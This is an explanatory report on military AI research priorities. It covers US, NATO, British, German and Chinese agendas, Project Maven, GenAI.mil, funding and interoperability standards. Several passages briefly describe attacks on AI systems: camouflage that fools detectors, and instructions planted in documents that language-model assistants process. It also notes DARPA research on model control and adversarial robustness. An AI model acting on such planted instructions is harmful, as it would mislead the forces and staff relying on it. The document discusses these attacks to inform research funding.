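# Military AI research priorities: interoperability, data security, robustness to attack and ethical use

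## What armed forces use AI for and where it can fail

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as picking out a vehicle in a photograph, summarising a report, steering a drone or forecasting how much ammunition a unit will need. The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War in its own documents since September 2025, defines AI in much the same way. As of February 2026, it counted 378 AI "use cases", or specific situations in which it uses AI. The count appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

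Armed forces that fund research in this field tend to name four goals. Systems from different makers, services and countries should be able to exchange information and use it correctly (interoperability). Data should reach the people who need it and nobody else (data security). Models should keep performing when conditions change or an opponent interferes (robustness). People should use these systems lawfully and ethically. Each goal addresses a way AI systems fail, and how a system fails depends a good deal on the kind of model it uses.

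### Detectors, language models and agents

A trained model is a large set of numbers, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Developers collect examples, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs are close to the answers the developers want. The code around the numbers can be short. In 2017, Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the Pentagon's first large AI project, described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python inside a larger container of software and hardware, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Most of a model's behaviour comes from the examples, so a buyer can't tell from the code how a model trained on images of forests will perform on images of desert. Engineers call such a gap between training data and real data distribution shift, and they find it by testing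 the model.

An image detector takes in a picture and returns boxes, each with a label from a fixed list and a score for how strongly that part of the picture matches the label. Cukor's project started with 38 classes of object, and analysts and engineers at the department had to sort and label its own footage before training could begin. If an object is not on the list, the detector can only leave it unmarked or give it the wrong label.

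Operators also have to choose the score above which a box appears on screen. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and the choice is harder when the objects are rare. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 patches of ground, ten of which contain a missile launcher. If it finds nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the empty patches, it raises about 100 false alarms, and only about one alert in twelve is a real launcher.

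Developers train a language model to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, contrasts such "foundation" models, which customers adapt to many jobs, with older models that developers built for a single task. A language model's outputs are not limited to a fixed list, and predicting likely words does not guarantee true statements, so a false statement can be as fluent as a correct one.

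An agent is a model, usually a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using software tools. The model writes a request, such as a database search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request, repeating this until the task is done. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. Good agents catch some of their own mistakes, which is one reason a test of single answers poorly predicts how an agent performs.

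### The main uses

The current wave of US military AI began with image analysis. In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, set up Project Maven with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Analysts had millions of hours of video to review. Cukor hoped software would let one analyst do the work of two or three. He told an audience that year that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

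The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, does much more than label video. Palantir, an American software company, supplies the platform. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, classes it as a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends or ranks options for a person to decide on. It draws in data from satellites and other sensors, runs detectors over the images, helps soldiers choose targets, passes strike requests up the chain of command, and stores the damage assessments afterwards. The army's 18th Airborne Corps developed this version in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco found that about 20 people using it could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. But the corps refined the system on practice targets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform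 against an enemy who is hiding or sending false signals.

Use of the Maven Smart System has nevertheless spread quickly. It grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, a period that includes the US campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Having fewer separate systems leaves fewer connections between them that can break, but a fault in one product affects many more people.

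General assistants came later and spread faster. GenAI.mil is a website where the Pentagon's military and civilian staff and its contractors use commercial language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok at the end of August 2026. It has cleared the site for sensitive but unclassified material and plans to put frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, on its secret and top-secret networks too. Staff and contractors use the site mostly for paperwork. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) mentions planning, policy, logistics and administration, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) gives the example of filling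 in travel forms.

Reports differ on how many people use GenAI.mil. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior research official, as saying in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried it and about half a million used it nearly every day. Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official. Mazol's number was probably out of date, because *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had reported the same 1.7 million from the department three weeks earlier. Staff had also built 100,000 agents on the site by April. The count of 378 use cases can hardly include each of those agents, so it reflects how the department files its AI projects more than how much AI it runs.

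Drones are a third use. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so a drone that flies itself is not necessarily one. At a Scarlet Dragon exercise in December 2025, an experimental autonomous "mothership" released smaller drones to demonstrate how to spread sensors across a battlefield, the Department of War reported. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates drone weapons in which AI handles only the last stretch to the target, for example after the link to the operator fails, from those that act alone throughout an engagement and from swarms that act in concert. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone efforts and begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous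 Warfare Command*).

Logistics gets less attention than any of these uses, although it is older. In the 1990s the US military planned the transport of people and supplies with the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, an early AI program that the Belfer Center counts as the first significant military use of AI. More recently, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) reports on a contract for software to manage the army's ammunition stocks. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, concedes that the department is much better at battlefield uses than at linking its supply data back through procurement to the manufacturers. Logistics errors can take weeks to cause harm, for example when shells turn out to be in the wrong depot well into a war.

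Other countries run comparable systems, though they publish less about them. The Belfer Center describes two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which process imagery and intercepted communications for targeting. It also describes Ukraine's use of Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. In China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

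### One report, from sensor to decision

The invented example below shows how these uses combine in handling a single report. Its steps follow the sequence Probasco describes for Maven.

A drone photographs a heavy vehicle under trees at the edge of a village. A detector draws a box around it, labels it "rocket launcher" and attaches a score of 0.81. The first possible error is a wrong label, which robustness research aims to prevent. The vehicle may be a timber lorry or a decoy built to attract a missile. A crew can also drape a real launcher in netting so that the detector misses it. Bad weather may also cause errors. Soldiers working with Maven noticed a detector getting worse as conditions shifted, and had the developers improve it.

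Next, the drone's software sends the label, the score, the time and the position to a system from another maker. This hand-over can fail even when both systems work as their makers intended. One system may give height above sea level and the other use height above a mathematical model of the earth, which differ by tens of metres in many places. A score of 0.81 from one maker's system may mean that such labels are right about four times in five, while the same score from another's may be a raw number that does not correspond to any rate of accuracy. The receiving system may have no category for "rocket launcher" and file the object under "truck". Interoperability covers these differences in meaning as well as cables and file formats.

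The receiving system then merges the report with what the force already holds, perhaps an intercepted radio call and a satellite image from the day before. The merged file needs protection because a spy who can read it learns what the force knows and how it found out, and an intruder who can alter it can add a false launcher or delete a school. But if access is too restricted, an allied unit that could have recognised the lorry may never see the picture. Maven restricts what each user sees by role and clearance, and Probasco credits that feature with helping NATO members join an exercise in 2023.

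Finally, software ranks the vehicle among other possible targets and an officer sees it on a list. In the real system, according to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account from the corps that developed it, the whole staff sees detections from satellite images appear in Maven in real time. The officer has to judge whether this is a lawful target, whether civilians are nearby and whether to wait. Ethical use depends on the officer actually making that judgement. Wood and colleagues point to automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, and speed makes it worse. Army leaders hope that Maven will help firing units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, either to strike or to dismiss a target. Spread evenly over a cell of 20 people, that leaves each person 72 seconds to check the information and make each decision.

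Success at one step does not make up for failure at another, and can make it worse. If the label is wrong, good interoperability spreads the error to more people sooner. If the display omits the score, the officer sees only "rocket launcher" and cannot tell that the software's output was uncertain.

### Who commissions the research

The central office in the United States is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads. It succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. According to GAO, its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025. The office now sits under the official in charge of research and engineering. The CDAO lists seven leading projects under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, including drone swarms, agents for battle management, simulation and GenAI.mil. The Defense Advanced Research Projects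 Agency (DARPA) funds riskier work that may be years from use. The services also have their own laboratories and budgets, and the Army Research Laboratory managed the main Maven contracts. Companies do much of the development. Probasco counted at least 21 private firms that helped develop the Maven Smart System.

NATO members pool research through the alliance's Science and Technology Organization, and its DIANA accelerator backs start-ups. Britain's Ministry of Defence relies on its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. China's armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities under a policy of "military-civil fusion", and Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, according to the Belfer Center. All of these funders now depend to some degree on commercial models that others trained, mostly for civilian customers.

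### Why "military AI" is too broad a label

Wood and colleagues argue that the phrase "military AI" covers too many different things for a single research programme on reliability. They examine decision support, target recommendation, autonomous weapons, logistics, the development of tactics and office work, and find separate problems in each, so a criticism of one system often does not apply to another.

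Different AI systems fail in different ways and need different research. A research team can measure a detector's errors by running it on labelled pictures and counting its mistakes. An opponent attacks it by changing how things look, with paint, netting or a printed pattern, and better training images or a second type of sensor may help. A chatbot's summary of a 40-page logistics report can't be scored the same way, because there is no single right answer. The chatbot typically errs by including a false sentence in an otherwise good paragraph or leaving out an important fact, and an opponent attacks it by planting instructions in a document that it will process. Research on defeating camouflage does nothing to fix these summaries, so a sponsor who asks for "robust AI" without naming the system may get good work on the wrong problem.

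Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is limited because real products mix their categories. They describe MetaConstellation as combining models that track objects in images with models that process text, and as letting users ask it questions in plain English. The detector and the language model in such a product may each pass their own tests, but together they may still turn a detection with a confidence score of 0.62 into the sentence "There is a launcher in the village," with no mention of the uncertainty. Testing each component separately would not reveal that error.

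## Deciding what a defence programme should research

No budget covers every weakness in every kind of system, so whoever sets a research programme has to rank the weaknesses before choosing projects. They can rank them by how likely each is to make a mission fail, how much loss of life, equipment or time that failure would cause, how much of the problem research could remove, and whether industry would do the work anyway.

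Sponsors usually ask how dangerous a gap is. However, research on a dangerous gap can still be a poor use of money, for example when a remedy exists but nobody has bought it. Two systems that measure height in different ways need a converter, which engineers already know how to write.

Much published advice addresses the question about industry. The think tank CNAS (2025) urged US agencies to favour work that companies have no commercial reason to do or to publish. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a programme built on the same idea, which brings together universities, AI companies and government agencies. DARPA argues that military systems must act faster than people can supervise, connect securely to old equipment and pass strict certification. Solving these problems brings no quick commercial return, so companies underfund them. The programme covers interpretability (making a model's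 behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping a system to its operator's intent) and adversarial robustness (resistance to attack). The Pentagon now divides work between its own offices in a similar way. Under a January 2026 reorganisation, the Defense Innovation Unit brings in commercial technology and DARPA develops what only the military needs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

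The industry test is hard to apply to a field as broad as "adversarial robustness". Companies have good reason to stop outsiders from hiding instructions in documents that an AI office assistant reads, because banks and hospitals buy these assistants too. They have much less reason to study how camouflage netting confuses a detector, so the test favours public money only for the netting research. The answer can also change over time. DARPA wants early public work to lower the risk until AI companies take over the work, and it plans to revise its list every six months.

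Most of the numbers in any ranking come from expert judgement. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) set out to rank priorities in AI reliability and security this way in *Expert Survey*, which covered 105 research areas, according to IAPS, the policy institute behind it. DARPA drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Consulting experts is quick, and for new technology there may be little other evidence. But a company that helps choose the research topics may benefit when public money pays for them.

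### A worked score

A sponsor can multiply the four answers into a rough score:

Score = yearly chance of serious failure × loss × share of the problem research could remove × share industry will not fund

Every number in this table is invented. Loss runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst outcome under consideration.

| Research area | Yearly chance | Loss | Research could remove | Industry will not fund | Score |
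|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing | 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Resistance to deception | 0.2 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| General model accuracy | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

If danger, measured as chance times loss, were the only criterion, general accuracy would rank first, with a score of 30 against 20 for each of the others. It ranks last because companies will pay for nine-tenths of the work themselves.

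Suppose investigators review recent operations and find few real attempts to deceive a model. If the estimated yearly chance of a serious failure from deception then falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the score for deception research drops from 4.8 to 1.2, below general accuracy. With the other numbers unchanged, deception research ranks first if the chance is above 0.25 and last if it is below about 0.06. Experts' estimates could easily differ by that much. The ranking therefore depends on evidence about real attacks, and collecting that evidence may be the best thing to fund first.

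Even good evidence about past attacks needs careful interpretation, because the chance of an attack changes as a force relies more on its models and opponents gain more by fooling them. A low count of known attacks may mean that opponents have not yet found deception worth the trouble, or that some attacks succeeded unnoticed. A sponsor would do better to try a range of attack probabilities and see whether the ranking of research priorities changes.

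The score also leaves out cost. If the data-sharing project costs twice as much as the deception project, the deception project removes more expected loss per pound spent. Lawful use also fits the formula badly, because a force is not allowed to make up for an unlawful strike with faster logistics. Legal duties work better as conditions that every project must meet. The score can then help the programme choose between ways of meeting them.

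### What governments have published

The Department of War (2026) set out its current approach in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 9 January. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, which means redesigning the way people work around AI as well as adding AI to what they already do. Seven projects lead the effort, each under a single accountable leader:

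- Swarm Forge tries out ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems.
- Agent Network develops agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, in terms too vague to tell what it will produce.
- GenAI.mil puts commercial models in the hands of all staff.
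- Enterprise Agents works out how to build and deploy agents for office work.

None of the seven projects has testing or resistance to attack as its main purpose. Interoperability and data access get more attention. Managers who buy AI must insist on modular open architectures (designs with published interfaces, so that another company can replace a component), and any office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of public release and lets a board waive testing rules that are not in statute. He requires "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts and redefines "responsible AI".

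Hegseth argues that the dangers of moving too slowly are greater than those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. In terms of the score, he is claiming that delay is the most dangerous gap. He may be right for some systems, but the memo contains no estimate of either risk.

Five months later, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Dated 5 June, it covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. It has four pillars. Adoption means getting the most advanced models to staff quickly. Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source technology to military needs. Assurance means making systems dependable and ensuring that no supplier can switch them off or materially alter them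 without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use.

Section 5(d) of Memorandum 11 is the nearest thing in it to a research agenda. It tells agencies to give priority to research on four properties, which the memorandum defines:

- reliability: performing as required, without failure, under given conditions
- robustness: keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions
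- steerability: the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives
- controllability: the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action

Distinguishing between reliability, robustness and controllability is useful to anyone writing a research contract. A detector that always works in clear weather but never in fog may be reliable under its stated conditions, but it is not robust. An agent that staff can stop at any time is controllable to that extent, even if nobody can steer it towards the right goal.

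Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden policy than change, but doubts that everyone will trust this administration to carry out the memorandum. Civil-liberties campaigners are harsher, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as "lip service".

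In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) named AI and autonomy, undersea technology, and space technology as the three priorities for the battlefield. It argues that focus makes the strategy affordable. Yet MeriTalk counts 14 priority technology areas, and the White House (2026) list of technologies has more than ten subfields under AI alone, including "adversarial robustness and AI security" and "interpretability and control". Such a long list is more useful to a laboratory for checking what is eligible than for deciding what comes first. More detailed plans were still to follow.

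NATO's members agreed their first AI strategy in 2021, and NATO (2024) released a revised one on 10 July 2024, after generative AI had spread. Its official summary lists four aims: to set an example of responsible use, to speed up adoption while improving interoperability, to protect the alliance's own AI and manage its risks, and to guard against hostile uses. The nine intended outcomes include "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance" and a shared testing system that would use test centres linked to the DIANA accelerator. The summary covers interoperability, security, robustness and lawful use but does not rank them.

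Britain's position is closer to Hegseth's but puts more emphasis on checking. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter dated 10 June, ministers and military chiefs tell staff that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. A new Rapid AI Delivery taskforce has four jobs: combining intelligence from many sources, operating where the enemy jams or degrades signals, automating planning, and running drone swarms. The letter also promises open-architecture purchasing, a legal and ethical framework, and work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

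*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a German proposal, is unusual in putting its research needs in sequence. It starts from civilian methods that already work in cars, factories and energy networks, and sets out what each would need before a force could trust it under attack. Adversarial testing and links that survive jamming come first, in 2026–27. Step-by-step certification and an open benchmark for robustness follow by 2029, then trials under realistic conditions with human operators. The proposal comes from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and is not government policy. The institute hopes to do some of this research, which is a reason to check the sequence against other advice.

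China publishes no comparable research agenda for its armed forces, so outsiders infer its priorities from plans and procurement requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of public requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for decision-support systems, tools to improve sensors and software to merge data. According to a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study, some requests were for support for strategic decisions using open sources, and others were for support for tactical decisions such as targeting. Janes reports that China's five-year plan for 2026–30, adopted in March, gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI, unmanned systems and networked information. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could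 Boost PLA Combat Power* lists the development of data resources among several military items new to such plans under Xi Jinping. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals.

This evidence indicates that data and connected systems are among China's top priorities, but it is weaker on everything else. A request for proposals records what an army wanted to buy, but the product may never have worked, and the most sensitive projects are unlikely to appear in public requests.

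### How the money is divided

Public figures on spending are incomplete, and none of these agendas divides its money between interoperability, data security, robustness and lawful use. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that the Department of Defense asked for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. It also reports that in 2022 basic and applied research together received less than 10% of the department's whole research and development budget, with basic research getting about a third as much as applied. That leaves basic research with under 2.5%. Most of the rest went on prototypes and on developing systems for operational use, so a proposal to find out why detectors fail competes for a small share of a very large budget.

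The newer US documents add little about funding. Hegseth's memo refers to existing programmes, extra money from Congress and a reserve fund, but gives no total. Memorandum 11 gives no figure for the research in section 5(d), and the whole memorandum depends on what Congress appropriates.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* covers £297.7 billion over the four financial years to 2029/30. It lists four AI items: £100 million for the Rapid AI Delivery taskforce, £100 million for Project FRONTIER (decision-support software and preparation for more powerful AI), £80 million for command software for land forces, and £20 million for underwater surveillance. These add up to £300 million, or about 0.1% of the total. The true share is larger, because AI is also part of the £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web, which links sensors, decision-makers and weapons, and of more than £5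 billion for autonomous systems. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) also mentions £400 million for a new innovation unit. The plan doesn't show how much of this money pays for testing or for resistance to attack.

A fund's terms can matter as much as its size. Sofia and colleagues describe AGILE, a €115 million European Union fund that aims to award grants within four months and get technology to armed forces within one to three years. Those terms suit a nearly finished product much better than a long study of why models fail.

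CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from around 2020, found that most Pentagon science programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention safety or security. It advised the Pentagon to concentrate on robustness research that companies neglect. US strategies now mention robustness by name, but the published figures cannot show whether spending has changed too.

### How funding calls shape research

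Funding also influences which problems researchers work on. Widder and colleagues collected 46,175 calls for proposals from a US government database and kept those from the Department of Defense, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the collection, group yearly editions of the same programme and sort passages by topic, then read selected calls closely.

Calls for research proposals repeatedly follow a pattern that has been labelled "one small problem". A call praises a technique, describes a limitation, and offers money to remove it. A 2021 call, for example, notes the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at games such as chess, then raises the question of whether it will work on practical problems. The limitation is often real, but each round of funding then goes only to fixing the next one, without any questioning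 of the technique itself.

Research fashions also change. Control theory was prominent in the late 2000s, network science from about 2012, and AI after that. In 2017 and 2018, some calls described deep learning, the method behind most current AI, as having "crippling fragility", and several ruled it out. A few years later, calls treated the advance of AI as inevitable while listing many of the same faults. Neighbouring subjects also shifted towards AI. In 2016, one fellowship programme's neuroscience topic covered soldiers' sleep loss, information overload and recovery from brain injury. Later editions kept information overload but replaced the rest with ideas for AI.

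Widder and colleagues argue that military funders and university researchers influence each other. Researchers describe their work in military terms to win grants, and agencies borrow whatever techniques are popular in universities. Widder and colleagues openly criticise military funding and call their findings indicative. They studied what agencies asked for but did not follow the resulting grants. Still, their argument offers sponsors a good practical lesson, which is that a call for proposals should start from a failure that somebody has seen or measured and leave applicants free to propose an unfashionable remedy.

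### Speed, assurance, allies or restraint

Much of the disagreement over priorities comes down to four positions, and each puts its weight on a different part of the ranking.

Supporters of putting speed first treat delay as the most harmful failure. AI improves so quickly that a force with last year's model may be at a real disadvantage, and soldiers can die because a useful tool arrived late. Sofia and colleagues cite evidence from Ukraine that quick software changes can influence battlefield results within months. Early use is also a form of research, because operators find faults that laboratory researchers didn't think to look for. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years".

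Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the removal of old barriers but argue that fielding a tool is not enough, because operators who do not know how a model fails learn to distrust it and work around it. They report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects and by mid-August had not disclosed their status. A further difficulty is that quick feedback catches only the mistakes that users can see. If an assistant puts the wrong date on a travel form, somebody complains that week, but a detector that an enemy could fool may appear to work perfectly until the enemy tries. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for office software than for targeting.

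Kane and Chaudhry give a reason to put assurance first: they want the capacity to evaluate AI systems to grow as fast as their use. In the Iran campaign, they write, US forces used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Generative models do many jobs and change constantly, so a single test at purchase is not enough. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so the figures don't describe today's models, but the wide range is a good reason to measure each model before relying on it.

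Memorandum 11 gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods, and it calls for an AI test range. The complaint that it leaves assurance without a responsible office is therefore slightly overstated, but the complaint about funding is right.

Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, treats speed and safeguards as requirements that must be met together. A more practical objection is that by the time a six-month evaluation ends, the supplier may have replaced the model, while soldiers keep using an older one with its own faults. If so, the best investment in assurance is research that makes good tests faster, which Britain hopes to get from its AI Security Institute.

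Interoperability with allies comes first because European forces in particular expect to fight as part of a coalition, and even a very good national system loses much of its value if it cannot join one. The framework in NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy* (2026) is only advice to member states until they join a network for a NATO-led operation, when it becomes mandatory. A country that ignored the standards during research then has to refit its systems when it has the least time. Working together also saves money. Britain plans to compare its programmes with those of its allies and look for trials to share.

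However, agreement among 32 countries is slow, and a standard can fix in place a design that engineers have already abandoned. This problem is worse because, as Sofia and colleagues point out, forces buy equipment over decades, while its software may need to change in days. Partners are also unequal. The British letter includes a plan to work with Washington on access to American frontier models, but the US government could withdraw any access it grants. NATO's strategy partly addresses these problems by calling for common data labels and access controls while leaving each country in charge of its own data. This requires much less agreement than a common model would.

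Humanitarian and arms-control bodies object to the ranking itself because they believe some systems should not be on the list. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. On this view, a programme should spend its money on predicting what a system will do and keeping people in control of it. Supporters add that software is easy to copy, so a lead may not last, and both sides can end up with faster weapons and less time to correct a mistake.

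The White House accepts part of this reasoning. In its August strategy, it grants that mutual restraint can sometimes deny rivals an advantage and free resources for other priorities, and gives the bans on biological and chemical weapons as examples. It does not propose the same for AI, and it insists on being ready to compete if others break their word. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Compliance would be even harder to check with AI, because a drone can be switched from remote control to autonomy without any visible change. Researchers can work on part of this problem, and through AI Forge, DARPA is already looking for ways to prove exactly what software a system is running. Inspectors would need something similar, and governments would have to be willing to let them in.

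## Making AI systems from different makers and countries work together

Interoperable systems must exchange information and use it correctly. Engineers can check the exchange quickly by sending a message and seeing whether it arrives. Correct use is harder to check, because a system can accept a message, misinterpret it and continue running without showing an error. Legal and doctrinal differences can also limit interoperability. Stanley-Lockman (2021) warns in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that if allies build AI decision aids on different assumptions in these areas, a coalition may field systems that some of its members can't use.

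It helps to split the problem into five levels, since each needs its own agreement and fails in its own way.

| Level | What the parties must specify | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | Frequencies, encryption, addresses, log-ins, what to do when a link drops | Messages don't arrive, or two units work from different versions of events |
| Message format | Fields, units, which fields are compulsory | The receiver rejects the message, or takes miles per hour for metres per second |
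| Shared meaning | Categories, definitions, what a confidence score measures | The receiver reads the message properly and draws the wrong conclusion |
| Exchange of models | File format, expected input, list of labels, hardware, training conditions | The model runs, but on images unlike those it learned from |
| Agreed procedures | Who may authorise what, whose rules apply, who is accountable | Everything works as designed and carries out a strike that one ally forbids |

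Failures lower in the table are harder to notice. A dead radio link is obvious within seconds, but a wrong category may go unnoticed until somebody investigates a bad strike.

### The arithmetic of a common standard

Suppose a force has 12 systems that all need to exchange data. If engineers link every pair directly, they need 66 links (12 × 11 ÷ 2). If everyone agrees on one shared interface, they need only 12 adapters, each translating between one system's format and the shared one. Adding a thirteenth system then requires one more adapter instead of 12 more links. With only three systems, engineers would need either three links or three adapters, so a shared interface would not reduce the number.

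Standards lag behind technology, so a new sensor may measure something for which the shared format has no field, and the adapter drops that data.

Suppliers often resist too, because a company that keeps its interface secret can charge for every connection and its customers find it hard to leave. Programme offices hesitate for other reasons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) reviewed 20 US weapon programmes, and those that had not adopted an open design cited the extra cost and time of the design work. The programme pays that cost now, while much of the saving may go to another budget years later.

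Sharing a model is riskier than sharing an interface, because any flaw in the model affects everyone who uses it. Suppose 12 forces each run their own detector, and each detector has a 10% chance of missing a vehicle with a new type of camouflage. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that all 12 miss it is one in a trillion, so at least one ally will almost certainly see the vehicle and can warn the rest. If all 12 forces run the same detector, the chance that everyone misses it is 10%. Real detectors are often trained on similar images, so the risk with separate models lies between those figures. Still, a common interface lets allies keep different models and compare their outputs, which is a good reason to standardise message formats before standardising models.

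### Standards for connections and messages

Military networks have to cope with links that drop. One remedy is to store data in a conflict-free replicated data type. Each unit can edit its own copy while cut off, and when the link returns, fixed rules merge the copies so that they all match. The matching data can still be false. In the Modern War Institute's *Shattering the Software Stovepipes*, Major Ryan McLean, who led the Maven programme as it spread to the US combatant commands, describes large investments in this technology, including a three-year, $100 million pilot with the defence company Anduril.

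NATO's main programme for connecting its members' networks is Federated Mission Networking, which grew out of the shared network that coalition forces built in Afghanistan after years of working on separate national ones. Members agree on specifications for services such as voice, chat and maps of friendly units, and on procedures for joining a mission network. Each country keeps its own equipment and connects it when an operation starts. They test the connections beforehand at an annual exercise called CWIX. The programme is meant to put staffs on the same network, and does not settle whether one country's detector applies the label "launcher" to the same objects as another's.

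NATO's standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, cover narrower jobs. STANAG 4586, for example, sets out how a control station communicates with another maker's drone. It has five levels, from receiving the drone's pictures indirectly to launching and landing it. A buyer should ask which level a drone supports, because an ally may be able to fly one compliant drone but only watch video from another.

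Britain's SAPIENT standard is closer to AI, because it deals with sensors that interpret what they detect. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) developed it, and it works in three steps:

1. A sensor analyses its own data and sends a short summary, such as the position, track and probable type of an object.
2. A fusion node, which is software that combines reports, merges the summaries from many sensors.
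3. The fusion node sends tasks back, for example telling a camera to look where a radar has found something.

Sending summaries instead of raw video saves a lot of bandwidth. According to the British government's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, the SAPIENT standard defines the information that components exchange but not how they work internally, so suppliers can protect their designs. The guidance also says that buying a whole system from one supplier can still be better for convenience, performance and technical support.

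Dstl's *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* sets out the rules for sensor reports. Each detection report must include identifiers and a location. If a sensor reports speed along map axes, it must give the unit (metres per second, kilometres per hour or miles per hour). If it classifies the object, it must name the type but need not give the probability that the type is right. A sensor can also report that somebody has tampered with it.

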